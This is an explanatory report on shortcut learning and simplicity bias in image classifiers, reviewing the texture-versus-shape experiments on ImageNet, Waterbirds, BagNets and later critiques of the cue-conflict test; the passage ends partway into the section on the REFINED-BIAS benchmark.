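# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias: why neural networks pick up colour and texture before shape

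## What a shortcut is and how it shows

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network solves its task by a rule that its designers did not intend and that breaks down when conditions change. The usual example is a classifier of animal photographs that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. It gets most cows right, because most photographed cows stand on grass, but it misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases like this from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and proposes one definition for them all. A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks (the shared datasets on which researchers compare models) but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions, such as real use.

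Much of the experimental work uses images, where competing cues are easy to see and alter. Understanding these experiments requires some knowledge of how a network learns a rule.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out a probability for each class. Training usually starts from random weights and a set of images that people have labelled, and then repeats four steps:

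1. The network computes class probabilities for a small batch of training images.
2. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that measures how wrong it was. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. At *p* = 0.5 the loss is 0.69; at *p* = 0.99 it is 0.01.
3. The training program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
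4. An optimiser moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each update uses a random batch instead of the whole training set. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that raises that probability, whether or not it involves the cow or its shape.

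A *cue* is a property of the input that carries information about the label, such as colour or shape. A *feature* is something the network has learned to compute from its input. Many papers use "feature" for both, but this report keeps the terms separate, as Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to avoid confusion. The *intended cue* is the one the designer wants the network to use. A *shortcut cue* predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter.

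### Why the ordinary test misses it

To check that a network has not just memorised its training images, designers hold back a random part of the labelled images as a test set and count how many the trained network gets right. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, so a cue that predicts the label in one predicts it about as well in the other.

Suppose a designer wants to train a network to tell cups from balls and has 100 training images. Shape matches the label in all 100. Most of the cups are red and most of the balls are blue, so colour matches the label in 95 images and indicates the wrong class in the other five. New images from the same source have the same proportions. The designer can also make a reversed-colour test by swapping red and blue, so that colour matches the label in only five images out of 100.

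| Rule the network has learned | Training images | Ordinary test | Reversed-colour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Go by colour, with the five exceptions memorised | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Go by shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the ordinary test, the colour rule scores 95%, five points below the shape rule. But in practice a designer sees one score, not the whole table, and a network that uses shape but misreads one object in twenty would also score 95%. A larger test set from the same source would measure that score more precisely but would not show which rule the network uses. If colour had agreed with the label in all 100 images, the ordinary test could not have distinguished the two rules.

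Splitting the same test images by whether the shortcut cue agrees with the label shows more than average accuracy does. The images where it agrees form the *majority group*, and those where it disagrees form the *minority group*. The colour rule scores 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, is therefore 0%, even though its average is 95%. To make this split, someone has to suspect colour first, and the data has to contain some images where colour and label disagree.

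### Rules inside rules

Geirhos and colleagues set out the same point more generally in their 2020 paper, as a series of nested sets of decision rules. Their illustration is a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. From the widest set to the narrowest:

- **All possible rules.** Most are useless. Answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel fails at once, because moons have white pixels too.
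- **Rules that fit the training set.** Some of these get the training images right and new images from the same source wrong, which is overfitting.
- **Rules that also pass the ordinary test.** In the toy task at least three qualify: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location.
- **The intended rule.** It also holds *out-of-distribution*, that is, on data from conditions that differ from those of training.

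Shortcuts are rules that work on ordinary test data but fail out-of-distribution. In the toy experiment, every training picture had either a star at the top right or bottom left, or a moon at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) easily classified new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so the rule a network learns depends on its design as well as its data.

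According to the paper, the intended solution depends on the observer, and the network had no way to infer from the training pictures of stars and moons that shape was the right answer. An out-of-distribution test also exposes only the shortcuts that it happens to break. Varying the size of the objects, for example, makes the pixel-counting rule fail but does not affect the location rule. The nested sets are also a simplification, because real networks can use several cues at once. Passing a test is a matter of degree, as with the colour rule and its 95%.

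Networks that learn shortcuts do generalise, but in unintended ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of networks that confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar", applying the label to images very different from photographs of guitars.

Their most telling real case comes from medicine. In a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not been trained on. The network could identify the hospital system behind a scan almost perfectly, for example from a metal token in the image, and hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is among their patients. Suppose a third of the scans at one hospital show pneumonia, and one in a hundred at another. A model that uses only the token can then sort the scans far better than chance, with no information about the lungs. This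 shortcut improves the score on the usual test, which uses scans from the same hospitals, but it fails on scans from elsewhere.

### Waterbirds

The shortcut in the pneumonia case was unplanned and discovered only afterwards. For controlled comparisons, researchers prefer a dataset in which they have planted the shortcut themselves, and the standard one is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut in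 place of the intended cue, the bird itself.

That gives four groups, of which landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minorities. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure accuracy on. To get the overall accuracy that an ordinary test set would have given, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set.

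They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to minimise average loss in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups. On test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) also reports perfect training accuracy in every group and poor test results on waterbirds on land. This looks like a milder version of the middle row of the table above. The network fits the exceptions it has seen, but what it learned from them only partly carries over to new ones. A network that ignored the bird entirely would score near zero on that group rather than 60%.

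Worst-group accuracy also depends on the length of training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same standard training after a few passes through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the briefly trained network scored close to that.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds nonetheless reflects more than reliance on the background. If 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set holds roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds. When an image is ambiguous, a network will do better on average by answering "landbird", which pushes it towards misclassifying waterbirds on land even if it ignores the background. The mix of species within the minority group also affects the score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with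 Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed that mix, and most of the existing training methods in its comparison then lost worst-group accuracy noticeably. The dataset remains useful because its shortcut is known, but a single score on it is weak evidence of how much a network relies on the background.

### Why shape is the comparison

In Waterbirds, the bird is the intended cue by design. For object recognition in general, the intended cue is usually taken to be shape, and the competing cues are usually colour and texture. *Texture* means an image region whose statistics are the same from place to place, such as fur or brickwork. By that definition, a close-packed crowd of bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is not. *Global shape* is the overall outline and arrangement of an object, such as the layout of a teapot's body, spout and handle. *Local shape* is the contours of its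 small parts, such as the curve of the spout.

In 1988 the developmental psychologists Landau, Smith and Jones reported that young children apply a new noun to other objects of the same shape. In the standard version of the task, an experimenter shows a child a made-up object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax". The child then decides which other objects are also daxes. One matches the original in shape, and others match it in colour, size or texture. By about the age of two, children in the original experiment systematically chose the object of the same shape over one of the same material or size. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review the next thirty years of work in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. Abdelrahim and Frank (2024), in *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, note the argument that the bias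 helps children learn their early nouns.

Kucker and colleagues concede that the original experiment's sample, effect sizes and statistical tests would not meet today's standards. They still consider the effect robust, because so much later evidence connects it to word learning outside the laboratory. Children's spoken vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than their age does, and when experimenters taught young children to attend to shape early, their noun vocabulary grew faster.

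The finding may not apply as broadly as its use in machine learning suggests. Geirhos and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, cite the 1988 experiment for the claim that shape is the single most important cue in human object recognition, but the experiment addressed a narrower question, how children extend a new name. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the test objects in the standard task have very simple shapes and the right answer is an exact match, so a child needs to know that shape is what counts but does not need to analyse how an object's parts fit together. The bias also varies with the kind of object. Three-year-olds learning English go by shape for plain objects, but when an object has eyes or other signs of being an animal, they look for a match in several properties, including texture. This complicates the comparison with networks, because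 the categories on which researchers later set shape against texture include cats, bears and elephants. Upbringing seems to matter as well. Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, in *The origins of the shape bias*, found that children and adults in the United States extended new words by shape more than Tsimane' speakers in the Bolivian Amazon did.

Shape is therefore a reasonable choice of intended cue for everyday objects, since people want a classifier to sort them roughly as people do. The choice depends on the task, and designers of a classifier that reads X-rays may hope it learns a better rule than the one humans use.

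The literature does not always separate two questions: which cues networks use, and why training leads them to use those cues. The first can be tested by measurement. Researchers reported from the 2018 experiments that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied mostly on texture. A common answer to the second is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit the data with simple functions or cues when complex ones would also work. But Geirhos and colleagues attribute what is easy for a network to learn to the combination of architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. If texture alone is enough to sort nearly all the training photographs, a network may rely on it for reasons that have little to do with gradient descent. Measuring which cues the network uses would give the same result whether or not gradient descent was responsible.

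## The ImageNet experiments that set texture against shape

Before 2018, the common view was that convolutional networks recognise objects by building up their shapes. In this view, the first layers respond to edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers identify a car from those parts. Geirhos and colleagues named this the shape hypothesis in their 2018 paper and tested it against the alternative that texture matters more.

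The shape hypothesis had experimental support. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three networks on 61 drawings of everyday objects, shown in colour, in greyscale and as black silhouettes. Although the networks had learned only from photographs, they named 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points in greyscale and by about another 30 for silhouettes, but remained far above chance. People also found the silhouettes considerably harder than the colour drawings.

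In another experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes that varied in overall proportions and in whether they looked spiky, smooth or cube-like. People mostly grouped them by the second property, and so did most of the networks. But spikiness is a property of short stretches of contour, so a network that used only local shape could produce the same grouping.

### How far small patches go

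Most of the networks in this debate learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct category is among the network's five most probable answers.

An early sign that ImageNet might not require shape came from work on generating textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, began with VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. Each filter in a layer of such a network gives a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the image. For each pair of filters *i* and *j*, the method multiplies their responses *F* at every position *k* and adds up the products:

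*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ

The resulting table of numbers, the Gram matrix, records which features occur together but not where they occur. To make a new image with the same texture, a program starts from random noise and uses gradient descent to change the pixels, not the network's weights, until the image's Gram matrices match the original's. For most natural textures, the new image is almost indistinguishable from a real sample. For a photograph of an object, the method produces a "texturised" version that keeps small regions but loses their arrangement.

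Gatys and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to identify the object in an ImageNet photograph from the Gram matrix of one late layer. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.7%, against 88.6% for the full network, so discarding the positions of the features lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But units in late layers respond to large regions of the image, so the features may still capture large parts of an object's shape.

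*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested a closely related network, VGG-16, on texturised photographs. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images hard to recognise. The comparison favours the network to some extent, because the texturising method builds images to reproduce the activations of a VGG network. The method also does not work with some newer architectures, including ResNet.

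Their main experiment avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use global shape. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which combine information at a single position. As a result, each unit at the top of the network receives input from only a small square patch of the 224-pixel-wide image. The patch is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The network scores each patch for all 1,000 categories and averages the scores over the image. They called it a BagNet, after older "bag-of-features" methods that counted local features and ignored their positions. Because a BagNet also ignores where features are, five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

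With 17-pixel patches, the BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to object recognition. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. Some of the patches it relied on were shortcuts. For example, it often identified the tench, a large fish, from human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up.

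BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without global shape. They do not show that texture alone is enough, because a 33-pixel patch can contain a local shape such as an eye or a beak. To test whether ordinary networks work like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a category's score add up exactly to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly did when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The sum was further from the joint effect in deeper networks such as ResNet-50, so these networks make more use of how distant parts of an image relate.

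### Local contours and whole outlines

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) mainly studied the difference between local and global shape. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19 gave a higher probability to the texture label for 23 images and to the shape label for the other 17.

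That is close to an even split overall, but shape won for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects and only three of the 20 animals. For most of the images, the network's first choice matched neither cue. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up from the same group, says the networks classified these images by texture, which is a stronger claim than the original counts support.

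The networks did worse when the images offered little usable texture. VGG-19's first choice of label was wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. It did much better on black silhouettes, with the correct label among its top five choices for 20 out of 40. Its errors suggested that it was using pieces of contour. For a simplified silhouette of a bear, drawn mostly with straight edges, its top answers included "warplane" and "studio couch".

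Baker and colleagues tested this idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. They altered each one in two ways:

- **Scrambled parts.** They rearranged the pieces of the object, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. The correct label stayed in the network's top five for five of the six. People who saw the images for one second named 23% of them correctly.
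- **Jagged edges.** They gave the outline a sawtooth edge, which kept the global shape but destroyed the local contours. The correct label was in the network's top five for none of the six. People named 92% correctly.

The contrast is large, but it rests on six images and one network. The scoring also favoured the network, which had five guesses where people had one. The sawtooth edge removed local contours, but it probably also acted as a misleading cue, because the network often labelled the images as curly-haired dogs such as poodles. Even so, the network's success on the scrambled images is hard to explain if it was relying on global shape. Showing that a network does not use global shape does not show that it uses texture, because it may rely on local shape instead.

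### Why silhouettes and edge drawings were not enough

Geirhos and colleagues compared people and four ImageNet-trained networks on the same images. They used 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal (including cats and elephants), five kinds of vehicle, and six other objects (including bottles and clocks). The researchers translated each network's 1,000 categories into these 16, so that "tabby cat" became "cat".

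The first tests took away one kind of information at a time. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and made greyscale, silhouette and edge-drawing versions of them. They also collected 48 texture images, such as close-ups of fur or, for manufactured objects, many bottles side by side. People and networks recognised nearly all the colour photographs, greyscale photographs and texture images. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

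The networks may have failed on edge drawings because the drawings were unlike the photographs they were trained on, so the failures don't show that the networks hadn't learned to use shape in photographs. In Baker and colleagues' study, for example, the number of silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly fell from 20 to nine when the researchers changed the figures from black to red, although the outlines stayed the same.

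### The cue-conflict test

The solution was to use *cue-conflict images*, which keep both cues but take the shape from one class and the texture from another, such as a cat with elephant skin. If the image still looks roughly like a photograph, the network's prediction shows which cue influenced it more.

Geirhos and colleagues made these images with style transfer, an extension of the texture method described above. A program adjusts the pixels of an image until its Gram matrices match those of a texture image, which gives it the new texture. The program also keeps the image's activations in a later layer close to those of an object photograph, which preserves the object's layout. The researchers used only object photographs and textures that all four networks had classified correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image could not be due to a network's failure to recognise one of the originals.

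The researchers paired 16 shapes with 16 textures and made five images of each of the 256 combinations, or 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, and so did not conflict. That left 1,200 images.

Each human trial began with a small square, shown for 300 milliseconds to fix the viewer's gaze. The image then appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. A noise pattern then covered it for 200 milliseconds. This mask was meant to limit the later stages of human vision, when higher areas of the brain send signals back to lower ones, because the networks in the comparison pass information in only one direction. Viewers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

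The study consisted of nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials in total. Only ten of the observers took the cue-conflict test with neutral instructions, but each saw all 1,280 images.

### Calculating shape bias

The measure that came out of this experiment is *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture category for 620 and some other category for the remaining 400. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 22.5%. The other 400 images, such as a cat with elephant skin classified as "dog", don't affect the score.

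A second network that gave 18 shape answers, 62 texture answers and 1,120 others would have the same shape bias of 22.5%. But it would have identified one of the two cues in only one image out of 15, compared with two thirds of the images for the first network. Shape bias measures the balance between the cues but not how well a network recognises either, a weakness that later critics took up. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks, so they plotted shape bias alongside the proportion of images on which each had recognised either cue.

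| | Shape decisions | Texture decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks chose texture more often than shape, and people almost never did. In the paper's best-known example, ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three answers was a cat. The networks differed considerably, with AlexNet close to an even split.

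Instead of giving neutral instructions, the researchers asked a separate group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture category, but these observers still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' preference for texture extended beyond the original four to deeper, wider and more compact networks, and beyond ImageNet to a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs.

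The strength of the networks' preference for texture depended on how the researchers made the conflicting images. In a control experiment they cut object silhouettes out of texture images, much as Baker and colleagues had done, and the texture bias was weaker. This is possibly because style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while a filled silhouette confines it to the object. The 22.1% figure for ResNet-50 should therefore be treated as a result for one method of making the images. The gap between people and networks is better supported because it appeared with both methods.

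### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

ResNet-50 might rely on texture because it cannot learn global shape, or because texture was enough to classify its training images. Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the training data and keeping the architecture the same.

The researchers built a new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Two photographs of lemurs might therefore have the brushstrokes of different paintings. The animal's outline mostly survives, but its surface is now unrelated to its label. The researchers used a faster style-transfer method than the one that produced the cue-conflict images, which made it practical to repaint all of ImageNet. Because the methods differed, a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test merely by getting used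 to one technique.

They used BagNets to check that the repainting had removed the local cues. They trained each network in the table below on one dataset and tested it on new images of the same kind.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, ordinary ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy, Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
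| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Accuracy fell more in models limited to smaller patches. The 9-pixel BagNet dropped from 70.0% to 10.0%, while ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, lost about 14 points. The 33-pixel BagNet still classified almost half the images correctly, so the repainting did not remove all the useful local information. Some local contours presumably survive the brushstrokes.

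After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. In many of the 16 categories, its shape bias was close to that of humans. AlexNet and VGG-16 also became more shape-biased.

The networks also transferred unequally between the two datasets. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet reached a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on the stylised images, while one trained on the stylised images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them. Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence that features based on shape generalise better. However, their appendix states that the stylised training started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% may be left over from that earlier training.

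The head start matters less for the shift in shape bias, because the network began with a preference for texture, and training on data in which texture was useless reversed it. So the architecture can classify mostly by shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does not require it to. The BagNet results suggest that this is because a network can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly from local patches, so learning how the parts of an object fit together would do little to lower the loss.

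Geirhos and colleagues described the texture preference as a possible shortcut and suggested that textures may also be easier to learn than shapes. They did not show that textures are easier, because they never compared how quickly a network learns each cue when both predict the label equally well. In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reported that convolutional networks trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. But the networks they trained on ImageNet still classified by texture most of the time, with every architecture and training objective they tried, so ease of learning alone does not explain the preference.

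### The claims about robustness and detection

The 2018 paper also claimed that a stronger shape bias makes networks more accurate and more robust to noise, bad weather and other disturbances that degrade the image. It argued that such disturbances easily damage textures but leave an object's outline mostly intact. Later studies contested the link between shape bias and robustness, and the paper's own figures were not conclusive.

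The network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on several kinds of distortion, including added noise and changes of contrast, but worse on blurred images. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, its corruption error was 77.3, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced the error to 69.3.

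Object detection, in which a network finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them, followed the same pattern. The network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6 on a standard benchmark, almost the same as the ordinary network's 70.7. Training on both stylised and ordinary images raised the score to 74.0, and a final round of training on ordinary ImageNet raised it to 75.1. That last network was also slightly better at classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a correct first choice for 76.7% of them compared with the ordinary network's 76.1%.

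The network trained only on stylised images did not share these gains, even though its shape bias had risen to 81%, which suggests that shape bias itself was not responsible for them. That network may have lost as much from seeing no natural textures in its last round of training as it gained from using shape. But the networks that improved had also trained on twice as many images, because each photograph appeared in two versions, and the extra variety could have helped them whether or not they relied more on shape.

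## Later tests of the texture finding

The evidence that ImageNet networks prefer texture comes mainly from the 1,200 cue-conflict images of 2018, which became the usual test for new models. Two recent papers argue that the test is faulty. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) concludes that convolutional networks (CNNs) depend mostly on local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still compares shape with texture but replaces both the images and the score.

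### Objections to the cue-conflict images

According to both papers, the textures contain more than texture, because style transfer also copies colour and short pieces of contour. The "bottle" textures of 2018, for example, were full of bottle outlines, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised a local shape. Kim and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing how well networks recognised each category in different kinds of image. Success on the texture cue correlated to some extent with success on pure shape images. Success on the shape cue correlated with success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so even the "shape" in these images seems to be mostly local.

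In the original test images, the texture also fills the background. A convolutional network adds up evidence from across the image, so it finds texture everywhere but the shape in only one region. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on versions of the images with the texture outside the object masked out. Shape bias, corrected for how accurately each model recognised shapes, rose consistently and substantially. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had raised scores on the original test. The mask also gives the object a clean outline, so part of the rise may come from shape being easier to see.

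There are doubts about the human results too. Participants in 2018 answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each category, which Burgert and colleagues think may have steered them towards shape. In the 2018 paper, people instructed to go by texture still leaned towards shape. This partly answers the concern, but the icons could have influenced them too if they chose from the same set. Kim and colleagues give a more direct reason for caution. When they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Some of the 95.9% preference for shape in 2018 may therefore have arisen because people could not identify the textures.

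Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many shapes or textures a network recognises. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also leaves out most of the answers a network can give, because it counts only 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not one of them, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". But this restriction makes little difference for ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 22% on the 16 categories and just under 20% when all 1,000 ImageNet categories count.

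These objections make the 22% figure hard to interpret, but they do not show that shape would win in a fairer contest.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also question what a contest can reveal. A network may follow texture in a cue-conflict image because texture is conspicuous there, without needing it to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time from photographs and measured how much accuracy fell:

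- To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. In a 3×3 grid, each square of a 224-pixel-wide image is about 75 pixels wide and can hold a whole eye or wheel, so this mainly disrupts global shape. In a 6×6 grid the squares are about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling them disrupts local shape too.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours of a very different colour. Fur blurs into an even surface, but the boundary between a dark cat and a pale wall stays fairly sharp.
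- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The test set had 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each photograph in one version only, for 200 milliseconds, and picked a category from a grid of words instead of icons. The score, relative accuracy, is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. An observer who correctly names 95 of 100 originals and 76 of their altered versions scores 0.80.

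| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture. The standard one was trained on photographs altered only by random cropping and flipping. The modern one was trained for longer and with stronger alterations, such as blending two photographs or erasing part of one. CLIP was trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The version tested is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them.

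The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, and almost three quarters when the 6×6 shuffle disrupted local shape. This is difficult to explain if the network classifies by texture, because shuffling the squares leaves the texture inside each one unchanged. The milder 3×3 shuffle reduced its accuracy by only 17%, which fits Baker and colleagues' finding that VGG-19 still recognised most silhouettes after they rearranged the parts.

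Using only 16 broad categories probably makes texture look less important than it is. When Burgert and colleagues scored a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, its relative accuracy under the texture filter averaged 0.62 per category. A network may need the coat's texture to tell dog breeds apart, and the Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the categories that depended most on texture. Disrupting local shape still lowered relative accuracy more, to an average of 0.24, and had the larger effect in 88% of categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

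The results also varied with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of natural photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images:

- **Natural photographs.** Shuffling did the most damage, while filtering and greyscale conversion had little effect.
- **Medical images.** Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most datasets, which included skin lesions and stained blood cells. The chest X-rays were already grey.
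- **Satellite and aerial images.** Reducing texture hurt much more than in the other two domains, perhaps because classes such as fields and residential areas are themselves texture-like patterns.

All the networks for natural photographs except the ImageNet model began from ImageNet-trained weights. These networks became more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture when the researchers trained them from scratch instead. Even so, the same architecture learned to rely on different cues in different domains, which is evidence against a fixed preference for texture in convolutional networks.

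### How far the suppression results can be trusted

The two alterations were not equally strong, which makes 0.80 and 0.28 harder to compare. By the paper's measures, bilateral filtering leaves about half of an image's texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of its shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more from shuffling. Gaussian blur, which removes more texture but also damages edges, gave similar patterns across the datasets, so the result does not depend on one filter. But no comparison in the paper removes equal amounts of shape and texture.

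Shuffling also adds new edges at the seams between squares. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by taking the thin lines around the seams of a shuffled image and drawing them over the original. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for real shuffling. The lines alone therefore caused roughly half of the loss. Not all of that half is due to the artificial edges, because the lines also interrupt some of the object's contours. The paper's texture measures cannot register the added edges because they are capped at 1, the value for an unaltered image.

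Before the 2025 study, *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) had used shuffling to compare versions of a smaller network, ResNet-18. After ordinary training, the network classified 67% of images correctly when they were shuffled in a 4×4 grid. Versions also trained on stylised images or edge drawings classified 38% and 34% correctly, and gave more than twice as many shape answers on cue-conflict images as the ordinary version. Among these similar networks, those that lost more accuracy from shuffling also made more use of shape.

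The same reasoning doesn't work for comparing people with networks. Suppressing a cue measures how badly an observer copes without it, which depends on what else the observer has learned as well as on how much it normally uses that cue. An observer who can fall back on another cue loses little. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle and the standard ResNet-50 kept 28%, but it would be odd to conclude that people use shape less. Training also matters because some modern training alterations resemble the shuffle, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the modern ResNet-50's improvement may therefore come from familiarity with cut-up pictures.

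Some of the disagreement with the 2018 paper comes from different definitions of shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues count the curve of a beak as local shape, but a style-transfer program can copy that curve as part of a texture, and the cue-conflict test then counts a network's response to it as a texture response. Both results are compatible with a standard ResNet-50 that relies heavily on small pieces of an object and much less on how those pieces fit together. But the suppression results are evidence against the stronger reading of the 2018 paper, that the network uses only the surface pattern in those pieces.

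### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately instead of combining two in one image. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories, such as hourglasses and clocks, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture.

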